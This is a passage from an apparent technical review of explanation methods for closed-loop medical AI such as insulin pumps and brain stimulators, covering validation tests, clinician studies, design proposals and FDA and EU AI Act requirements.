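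A patient model can forecast well and still answer such questions wrongly. In recordings, large insulin doses usually accompany meals and high glucose, so a network can forecast well by learning that insulin precedes high readings. If a dose is then removed from its input, the network may wrongly predict lower glucose. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* warns that small biases can look acceptable under past treatment and still lead to unsafe control when the treatment changes. Counterfactual questions involve such a change. Before using a model for explanations, the developer should at least check that more insulin lowers its predicted glucose, after a realistic delay and by a realistic amount.

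A second, independent simulator is a useful check on counterfactual explanations. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) looks for a treatment that would have changed a survival predictor's output for a casualty from death to survival, then tests that treatment in Pulse, a physiology simulator that shares none of the predictor's parameters. If Pulse and the predictor disagree, the counterfactual may still be true of the predictor, but there is no good reason to believe it of the patient.

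Published counterfactuals for insulin dosing vary in how strong a conclusion they can support. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates alternative dose sequences for a learned controller in the UVA/Padova simulator, and all three of its methods beat the baseline on the paper's main measure. But each sequence covers only one hour, so most of the insulin's effect comes after the sequence ends. *A Proof-of-Concept Simulation-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Decision-Aware Diabetes Modeling* (2026) plots glucose after smaller meals or a walk, and describes the values as qualitative demonstrations, not clinical estimates.

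A fast stimulator allows a more direct test. If its effect on the brain signal appears and fades within seconds, a clinician can compare many similar moments with and without a rise in current, in random order, so the alternative is observed instead of simulated. Because this test changes the treatment, it belongs in an approved study or a supervised clinic session.

### When something other than the model decided

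A filter may have altered the reading before the model received it, and a safety limit or the patient may have overridden the model's output afterwards. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning, predictive control and a separate limiter, and tests them together on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children.

The simple pump from the first example shows how to measure each such component's contribution to a dose. Suppose the sensor briefly reads 260 mg/dL with no trend. A filter smooths this to 210, the controller calculates 4.6 units an hour, and a limiter caps the rate at 4. An analyst can replay the cycle with each component switched off.

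| Filter | Limiter | Rate delivered (units an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 6.6 |
| On | Off | 4.6 |
| Off | On | 4.0 |
| On | On | 4.0 |

Together, the two components lowered the rate by 2.6 units an hour. Switching off only the filter changes nothing, which could make it seem irrelevant, but the Shapley calculation averages over both orders of switching the components off and attributes 1.0 of the reduction to the filter and 1.6 to the limiter. This split fairly describes how the system is built, but for this one dose it is more useful to know that the limiter set the rate. Any steady filtered reading of 195 or more would have produced the same 4 units an hour, so glucose had no influence on the dose at that point, however large its attribution in the controller.

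The explanation should therefore begin with the last component that changed the action. If that was a limit, the screen should name it and give the reading at which it would no longer have applied. At 14:00 in the earlier example, the pump would have stayed off unless glucose had been falling by less than 2 mg/dL per cycle. The model's attribution can follow, with a note that it explains the dose the model proposed. If the patient had suspended the pump, the suspension explains the action, and no attribution is needed.

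### The device's own pulses in the signal

A brain stimulator can register its own pulses as brain activity. The pulses are measured in volts and the brain signal in millionths of a volt, so even a small trace of a pulse left after filtering can affect the reading.

Leftover energy from the pulses can also appear at a misleading frequency. Suppose a device gives 130 pulses a second and samples the signal 250 times a second, as the approved Parkinson's stimulator does. The pulses also contain energy at 260 Hz. At that sampling rate, a 260 Hz wave produces the same samples as a 10 Hz wave, because it completes exactly one extra cycle between samples. Clinicians choose the control signal from the range of 8 to 30 Hz, which includes 10 Hz. An analogue filter before the sampling step should remove most of this energy. If some gets through, a higher current raises the measured power, which can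 cause the device to raise the current again until it reaches its upper limit.

An attribution to the control band would pass the faithfulness tests even though the decision was wrong, as with other electrical interference. Some implants reduce the problem with blanking and waiting periods, but both leave gaps that a network could learn to recognise.

A bench test can measure the artefact that remains. The developer puts the leads in salt water, runs the stimulator at each setting and records the signal. With no brain tissue in the water, the recording contains only artefact and electronic noise. The developer then adds it to a quiet stretch of brain signal taken without stimulation, and runs the brain signal through a copy of the deployed model with and without the added recording. The difference between the outputs estimates the artefact's effect. This works only while the amplifier stays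 within its range, because a saturated amplifier doesn't simply add the two signals.

In the clinic, timing can also help distinguish artefact from the brain's response. When the clinician raises the current in a single step, the artefact changes almost at once, whereas the brain's response usually builds up more slowly. If the current is recorded alongside the signal, an analyst can look for power that changes in step with the current. The explanation can then flag that reading as possible artefact instead of presenting it as a symptom.

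### Controllers that change while in use

If a controller adapts after March, an explanation of a March decision is still true of that decision, but a patient who uses it in June to predict what the pump will do may be wrong. Labelling each explanation with the model version, as the decision record already requires, prevents the analyst from mixing up explanations of different versions, but it doesn't tell the patient what changed.

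Comparing two versions of a controller can show how feedback has changed its behavior. Suppose the simple insulin pump has reduced its weight on glucose level from 0.04 to 0.03 since March because the patient has become more sensitive to insulin. At a steady 180 mg/dL, the March version would deliver 3.4 units an hour, and the current version delivers 2.8. The analyst can report that the pump is delivering 0.6 units an hour less than it would have in March because it now responds less strongly to high glucose. This comparison requires only the two saved states and one extra run.

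Explainers prepared in advance are harder to keep accurate when the controller keeps changing. Beechey and Şimşek trained an explainer alongside a program that was still learning to play Mastermind, and varied how often they updated the explainer. With one or two explainer updates per program update, the explainer's error jumped when the program improved quickly, but with ten or fifty it stayed fairly low. An implant with little spare power could hardly run ten training steps for its explainer every time the controller adjusts itself. The errors were also largest when behaviour changed most, which is when a patient would be most likely to want an explanation.

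They reject sampling for this purpose because it has to start again whenever the policy changes. For a medical device that needs only a few explanations a week, starting again is an advantage because the explainer retains nothing from earlier versions of the controller. The analyst loads the saved weights and internal state for the decision in question.

### People who act on explanations

An explanation can change the treatment even if the device never receives it. Suppose the patient in the first example reads at 14:00 that the pump has stopped because glucose is falling, and eats a biscuit. Glucose rises, and an hour later the pump delivers insulin that it would otherwise have held back. The pump still satisfies non-interference, since it gives the same output for the same readings. But the readings have changed because the patient, who is part of an outer loop around the device, acted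 on the explanation.

If explanations led patients to suspend their insulin pumps too often, treatment would get worse even with a flawless controller and a faithful explainer. No test with recorded inputs can detect this, because the inputs stay the same whatever patients do after seeing an explanation. The developer would have to randomly assign users to see explanations or not, then compare glucose, changed settings and manual overrides between the two groups.

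Some systems are designed to address the outer loop. *GlyTwin* (2025) suggests changes in behaviour that would have kept the glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes in range. It checks these suggestions with a simulator based on the UVA/Padova model and with a learned classifier. The classifier is right only about 80% of the time, so advice that passes only that check is a weak basis for changing a meal or a dose.

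The best evidence on how explanations affect dosing comes from outside closed-loop control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies the network mentioned earlier, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and helped junior clinicians adjust doses more accurately. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 recorded cases, and the researchers compared their choices with an expert panel's.

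| What the clinician saw | Mean error (units) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Data and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Data, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The full system significantly reduced the error compared with no AI, but adding the explanation to the recommendation made no statistically significant difference. All clinicians saw the three versions in the same order, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

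In ten further cases, He and colleagues kept the same network for recommending doses but replaced the explanations with false ones, made by shuffling inputs and contributions, without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were especially vulnerable to the false explanations. A patient adjusting a pump at home would probably have less training than any of these doctors, so an unfaithful explanation is a safety problem even when it can't affect the controller.

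### Feeding explanations back into the model

Some designers let explanations change the model directly. In *SCI*, Meesala (2025) regulates the quality of explanations. The system scores each explanation between 0 and 1. If the score is too far from its target, the system adjusts the parameters that produce both the predictions and the explanations, and keeps the change only if the score doesn't drop. Corrections from experts can also influence the update, up to a limit.

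Such a design deliberately gives up non-interference. Meesala reports that accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of a fixed model's, but a model with similar accuracy can still produce different outputs. With 100 input features on a GPU, the updates also take about 12 of the roughly 79 milliseconds in each cycle. In a closed-loop device, the patient would receive treatment from a model that changed because its explanations were unclear.

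Part of the score rewards clarity rather than truth. In one of the paper's definitions, the system distributes probabilities $q$ over $k$ possible findings, such as arrhythmia or a loose electrode, and the score is

$$SP = 1 - \frac{H(q)}{\log k},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If one of four findings gets 97% and the others 1% each, the score is about 0.88, whether or not that finding is right. For classification, the target rises with the model's confidence, so a model that is confidently wrong gets pushed towards a clearer explanation of its mistake.

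The reported gains are hard to interpret. Meesala found that the gap between score and target was 38% smaller with SCI than with fixed explainers such as SHAP, but only SCI adjusts itself to close that gap. The results table also lists SCI's mean score as 0.62 times that of the fixed system, although the text describes the score as rising. More independent evidence comes from a small pilot in which three experts rated 50 events each and preferred SCI. The main results come from recorded data with no live human feedback.

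One of its examples simulates a problem that real devices have, an electrode coming loose from a patient in intensive care. The fixed explainer kept citing the corrupted signal. SCI gave the unreliable features less weight, and its explanation shifted to the artefact within three to five time windows. A developer can get part of this benefit without changing the controller by running the signal-quality check alongside it and attaching a warning to the explanation.

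He and colleagues instead use human judgement to adjust the explainer, leaving the dosing network unchanged. Experts reviewed the explanations, and the researchers turned the experts' objections into mathematical constraints on the explainer. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. The experts considered that wrong, and in the constrained explainer's version, the combination raised the dose. Across 40 cases, the share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

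That approach preserves non-interference, but its explanations may not be faithful to the network. If the network did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation had revealed a dangerous fault and the constraint hid it. The evaluation mostly measures agreement with doctors. The explanations showed a broadly similar pattern to a separate measure of which inputs the network depends on, but this comparison can't establish whether an individual explanation is faithful. It would be safer to use the same constraints as an alarm. When an unconstrained explanation breaks one, the system would show it to an engineer, who would replay the decision to find out whether the explainer or the network is wrong.

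### What people have tried in patients

The most advanced live evidence comes from insulin delivery, although it concerns the outer loop. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes a six-month randomised trial that gave users of automated pumps their own simulated twins. The twins helped optimise the pump settings every two weeks, and users could replay what-if scenarios. Time in range and long-term glucose improved, but the trial combined new settings with the replays, so it can't show how much the replays contributed. The replays showed what other settings would do to the patient, but didn't explain why the controller chose a dose. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai put He's system into use in December 2022, but the measured effects on clinicians come from recorded cases.

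The 2026 scoping review describes no explainer that runs beside a brain stimulation device during treatment. The bench test for artefacts and the replay of saved decisions are the obvious places for that field to start, since neither requires changing an implant.

INTELLiVENT-ASV ventilators treat patients in real time, but their rules are published, so explaining them is little test of an explainer. A 2018 system by Lundberg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, explained predictions of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetist decides how to respond to such a prediction. An explainer for an automatic ventilator or infusion pump would also have to account for the oxygen or drug the machine had already given.

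## Fitting explanations to users and regulators

Nobody can read an explanation within a stimulator's control cycle, so it only has to reach each reader before their next chance to act on the treatment.

### When each user can act

| User | Next chance to act | Tolerable delay | Useful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a stimulator | When symptoms or side effects appear | Seconds to minutes | Whether the therapy is on, paused or at a limit, and how to switch it off |
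| Patient with an insulin pump | Before a dose has had most of its effect | Minutes | What the pump is doing, how much insulin is still active, whether a reading looks faulty |
| Clinician beside a ventilator | Within the next few breaths | Seconds | Which limit or alarm applies, and what the machine will do next |
| Clinician at a visit | When changing the settings | Weeks, if the summary is ready by the visit | Patterns over the whole period, with examples |
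| Engineer or investigator | After an incident | Days or weeks | Full replay of single decisions, with several explanation methods |

A patient whose speech slurs when the stimulation current rises needs to know how to lower it, and attributing the rise to beta power would not help. The device can report whether the therapy is on and whether a limit applies without an explainer. The case for a prompt explanation is strongest for the insulin pump, because the patient can still counteract a wrong dose. Even there, a sensor warning and the amount of insulin still active would help more than a list of attributions.

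A clinician at a visit, by contrast, has too many decisions to review. If the last visit was 100 days ago, a 10 Hz device has made about 86 million decisions since then. A useful summary would count how often each safety limit applied, show what usually preceded a rise in current, and compare the device's behaviour with the previous period. It should also include a few randomly chosen decisions as well as striking ones. A computer can prepare this summary overnight using slow methods.

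People who need information within seconds or minutes mostly need to know the device's status, and those who need detailed attributions can wait. Only software could use a full attribution in every cycle, for instance to stop treatment when the attributions are unusual, but that would make the explainer part of the controller.

### What 20 clinicians asked for

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on what clinicians want. The researchers interviewed 20 clinicians (13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists), 16 in Germany and four in Switzerland. The interviews averaged 34 minutes, and the researchers counted how many clinicians raised each theme.

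| Theme | Clinicians (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Strongest concern was the output: its safety, benefit and clinical relevance | 11 |
| Little value in technical details, such as the type of algorithm | 9 |
| Charts and statistics help in understanding the training data | 9 |
| AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it | 8 |
| The device needs clearly defined safety boundaries | 7 |
| Willing to use a model despite its opacity | 6 |
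| Doubt that training data cover the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| Interest in formal explanation methods, without prompting | 3 |

The seven who stressed safety boundaries wanted hard limits on what the device could do, for example while a patient is driving. They were asking for a safer device more than for an explanation, but an explanation that first names the limit that set the dose would at least show them the boundary being applied. The three who mentioned formal methods wanted to see the most important inputs or to explore what-if scenarios.

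Attributions can matter even to people who don't ask for them, as one clinician's story shows. In a joint project, a hormone level turned out to be significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised it as nonsense because the hormone merely indicated a drug that only very sick patients received. The clinician could object only because they could see which input mattered.

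Schopp and colleagues also point out that clinicians generally have no training in reading brain signals or their frequency content. This weakens the argument that a stimulator is readable if its inputs are band powers. "Beta power contributed 0.5" is a complete explanation for an engineer, but many clinicians would need to know how beta power has varied with the patient's stiffness.

Twenty interviews are good for finding out which views exist and why people hold them, but poor for measuring how common each view is. If one clinician in ten held a certain view, 20 randomly chosen interviews would have an 88% chance of including it. Even in a random sample, though, finding a view in 3 of 20 interviews would be compatible with anything from about 3% to 38% of all clinicians holding it.

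This sample was not random. The researchers found participants through publications, institutional websites, a registry of brain stimulation centres and referrals, and required at least one publication in the field. Nine of the 20 were professors and only two were women. Seventeen participants did not mention formal methods unprompted, but that doesn't mean they rejected them. Many participants noted that AI is still rare in these devices, so they were largely describing needs they expected to have. The researchers recommend methods such as SHAP because, they say, clinicians responded positively to such tools, but three unprompted mentions are too few to support that claim.

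### NeuroXplain

Schopp and colleagues drew on these interviews for NeuroXplain, the reference design in their 2026 viewpoint. They start from the Summit RC+S research implant, add an explanation dashboard, and set requirements for the parts that already exist:

- The dashboard shows the brain signal for a chosen period, with its timestamps, the patient's activity and the current stimulation settings. It can add symptom data from other connected devices. Next to a recommendation from the AI, it shows the supporting clinical evidence, possible side effects and expected benefit.
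- The data management system records continuously, checks the quality of the data and runs attribution and causal models on it. A large language model could then present the results.
- The research programmer, which the clinician uses, presents recommendations for approval at routine sessions. The clinician can label each one "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and the system records where the two disagree.
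- The patient programmer reports the status of the therapy in plain language and lets the patient switch it off.

Most of the explaining would therefore happen at a visit, which fits what the different users can do. But the published dashboard is only a mock-up with dummy data, and it comes with no evidence that the system can produce it from an implant's recordings or that clinicians would understand it.

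This implant is also easy to explain because its detector is linear. The viewpoint describes the detector as a support vector machine with eight inputs, while other sources report linear discriminant analysis. With either model, the dashboard could show the exact terms that make up the score. A working version on this implant would be a good test of the display, but not of an explainer for a neural network.

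A manufacturer would need to change three parts of the design before adding it to a validated device. First, the clinicians' labels feed back into the learning algorithm, so the model in use would gradually diverge from the one tested in the trial. The manufacturer could instead store the labels for the next version and validate that version separately. Second, Schopp and colleagues suggest combining several analysis models, for instance by majority vote, but a vote among other models does not explain what the deployed model computed. Third, a language model can write a fluent sentence that the attributions don't support. Fixed sentences with numbers filled in from the decision record would be safer, though duller to read.

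The dashboard shows evidence and expected benefit, which give clinicians reasons to accept a recommendation but don't explain why the model made it. Clinicians may well want those reasons more than an explanation of the model. The screen should distinguish the two, because the model may have chosen a treatment in response to electrical interference even when published evidence strongly supports that treatment.

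### Explanations under time pressure

Wabro, in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, argues that explanations can make urgent care worse. He and two colleagues interviewed software engineers in computational cardiology and analysed the ethical problems the engineers described. He argues that explanations can contain errors, and that finding them often takes careful study, which is impossible in an emergency. A doctor might therefore act on a false explanation and injure a patient. Wabro concludes that a well-designed black box may be ethically preferable to a less well-designed explainable system.

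The conclusion is easy to accept when it is framed as a comparison between a good system and a worse one, but it is harder to say whether the same model is safer with or without its explanation. The insulin experiment by He and colleagues offers some evidence, because false explanations misled junior doctors in particular. The clinicians were working through recorded cases with no patient waiting, which suggests that false explanations are hard to spot even in calm conditions. The experiment didn't vary the time available, so it can't show that urgency makes the problem worse.

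One reply to Wabro is that hiding the explanation doesn't prevent over-reliance, since a hurried doctor can accept a bare recommendation just as uncritically. Another is that genuine explanations may improve decisions, as in the pilot study by Alattal and colleagues. However, that study also raised concern about over-reliance, and the clinicians in He's study gained no statistically significant benefit from explanations over the recommendation alone. People can also learn to read a small set of standard messages before an emergency, as pilots learn their warning lights.

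Closed-loop devices avoid much of the problem because nobody approves each dose. Wabro's concern applies when someone considers overriding the device, such as a nurse deciding whether to turn off a ventilator's automatic mode. The screen should then show facts the device can establish directly, such as that a sensor has come loose or the oxygen has reached its limit, and attributions can come later.

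Researchers could settle more of this with an experiment that puts clinicians in front of a simulated ventilator, randomly shows or hides the explanations, varies the time limit between short and long, and makes the controller fail in some runs. They would count failures to override a faulty controller separately from needless overrides of a working one. If explanations increased failures to override only under the short time limit, Wabro would be right about urgency. If explanations increased them under both limits, time pressure would not be the main cause.

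### Rules in the United States

In 2023, the FDA finalised its guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, its term for devices of this kind. The guidance covers topics including sensors, human factors, and the fallback mode for when automatic control fails. FDA guidance makes non-binding recommendations.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more recent and deals with AI directly, but it is still a draft. The agency published it in January 2025 with the label "Not for implementation". An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency publishes if it has the resources. On 1 October 2026, the agency made it one of its top priorities for the coming fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The draft has appendices on usability evaluation and on model cards,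 which are short summaries of a model for its users. A clinician can learn from a model card what a device is for and how well it performs, but not why it made a particular decision, such as raising the current at a given moment.

In the US, some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation partly because it explains its recommendations, but closed-loop devices can't qualify. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists four conditions for the exemption. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation. Another is that the software doesn't analyse signals or patterns from measuring equipment, and the FDA counts continuous or repeated measurements as a pattern. A separate program that explains a pump's decisions from its glucose readings would probably fail that condition and remain regulated, even if it ran on a phone.

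The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the revision removed a discussion of two considerations central to Wabro's argument: automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily) and whether the clinician has to decide quickly.

Even less is settled when a language model writes the explanations. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no current regulatory expectations.

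### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for medical devices do not apply until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council set that date in an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

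The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that these include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. EU device law puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class, so they need that assessment. But the AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, so a stimulator that only compares a signal with thresholds set by a clinician may fall outside the definition.

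Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of the first three articles below. The last row follows the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Article | Duty | Does it require explaining single decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime | No, although logs can make later explanations possible |
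| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output, and receive clear instructions | Not expressly |
| 14 | People can monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely | Not expressly |
| 86 | An affected person can ask for an explanation of a decision | Yes, but only for systems listed in Annex III |

Article 13 mainly requires manufacturers to inform users about the system. The instructions must state its purpose, accuracy and known risks, and describe, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If a device has no explainer, the manufacturer has no such ability to describe, but the device's operation must still be transparent enough for deployers to interpret what it does.

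The duty in Article 13 is owed to deployers, which the Act defines to exclude anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A clinic that uses the device under its authority can be a deployer, but a patient with a pump at home probably isn't, so the article helps such patients mainly through their clinicians.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to remain aware of automation bias. They can't review each decision of an implant that acts ten times a second, so hard limits, a stop function and regular summaries are a more realistic way to comply.

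Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives a person the right to an explanation of a particular decision. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, whereas medical devices are high-risk through Annex I. It also applies to decisions that a deployer takes based on the system's output. In a closed loop, the device acts on its own output, so there is usually no such decision. These limits are easy to miss, and in the interview study Schopp and colleagues cite Article 86 as a legal standard that developers of closed-loop neurotechnology should meet.

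Patients may also be able to get an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Whether a single insulin dose counts as such a decision is a legal question, and a manufacturer should not assume that it doesn't.

Some of the AI Act's duties may be narrowed before they apply. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because device law already gives equal or better protection. These include Articles 12, 13 and 14. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, had wanted device law to be the only route and objected to parallel duties. Taylor Wessing notes that a Commission proposal of December 2025 would go further in that direction by making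 device law the main framework. A manufacturer planning for 2028 can't yet know exactly which transparency duties will apply.

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, runs AI Airlock, a testing scheme in which companies and the regulator work through difficult questions using real AI products. The scheme creates no general duty to explain decisions, but it could be a good place to ask what evidence would show that an added explainer is safe.

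### When an added explainer needs review

When a manufacturer wants to add an explainer to a stimulator already on the market, the general legal tests depend on what the change does, even if the manufacturer describes it as only an explanation feature. In the US, devices such as brain stimulators go through premarket approval, and the approval holder needs the FDA's agreement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. For devices cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route, the threshold is a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use.

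The AI Act has a different test for changes, which applies alongside the EU's rules on changes to devices. In the text given by Osborne Clarke, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

The evidence for or against a review also has to cover the people who act on the explanations, because the on/off comparison tests only the machine.

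| Design | Case against new review | Case for new review | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers replay records that the device already exports | The device and its users' behaviour stay the same | Weak, unless the results reach patients or change settings | Proof that the device's software is unchanged |
| A phone app explains those records to patients | The device's software stays the same | Patients may act on the explanations, and the app may itself be a medical device | Faithfulness tests and a study of what users do |
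| An explainer runs in the background on the device's chip | Outputs and timing stay the same in every test | It shares memory, power and heat with the controller | On/off and overload tests, a worst-case time limit, battery measurements |
| The manufacturer recompiles the network to expose extra results | Outputs are bit-identical on recorded inputs | The compiled model is a new build | Comparison of the two builds, especially near thresholds |
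| The manufacturer retrains the model, or explanations adjust it | None | The patient gets a new controller | New clinical evidence |

The first design has the strongest case for needing no review. The second is most likely to mislead a manufacturer, because patients may misread the explanations even if the non-interference result is perfect. The audience for an explanation can therefore matter as much as where the explainer runs.

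A small usability test can easily miss such misreadings. If one patient in 50 would respond dangerously, a test with 15 participants has only a 26% chance of including anyone who does. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 150 participants. A manufacturer that tests fewer people can support its case by limiting what the explanation prompts patients to do, and by monitoring suspensions and manual doses after release.

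The AI Act raises a further difficulty for the third design. Identical outputs and timing are good evidence that the device still meets the Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness. But the Act also requires that people can interpret and oversee the system, and an explainer is meant to change how well they can do so. The more natural reading of the Act is that a change matters only if it puts compliance in doubt. A strict reader could argue that an explainer affects compliance even when it improves it, so a manufacturer should ask its assessment body before relying on the more natural reading.

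An explainer that is a trained network also needs classifying under the Act. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience no longer counts as one. This exception doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health. It could plausibly cover an explainer that only engineers use, but it would be hard to apply to one that influences when a patient suspends insulin.

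For a device still in development, the manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by including the explainer in the original submission. If the explainer isn't ready, US manufacturers can describe it in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised such a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each. The plan would have to specify the explainer's design and the tests it must pass. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept an explainer in such a plan, but non-interference suits the format well because the manufacturer can state the pass criteria in advance. Under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is also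 not a substantial modification.

The EU AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on sale before its duties begin, but a significant change to their design ends the exemption. Adding an explainer to an older stimulator after August 2028 could subject the whole device to the Act, including requirements for logging and data quality that its makers never designed for. Explaining its decisions by replaying existing records avoids that risk because it leaves the implant's design unchanged.
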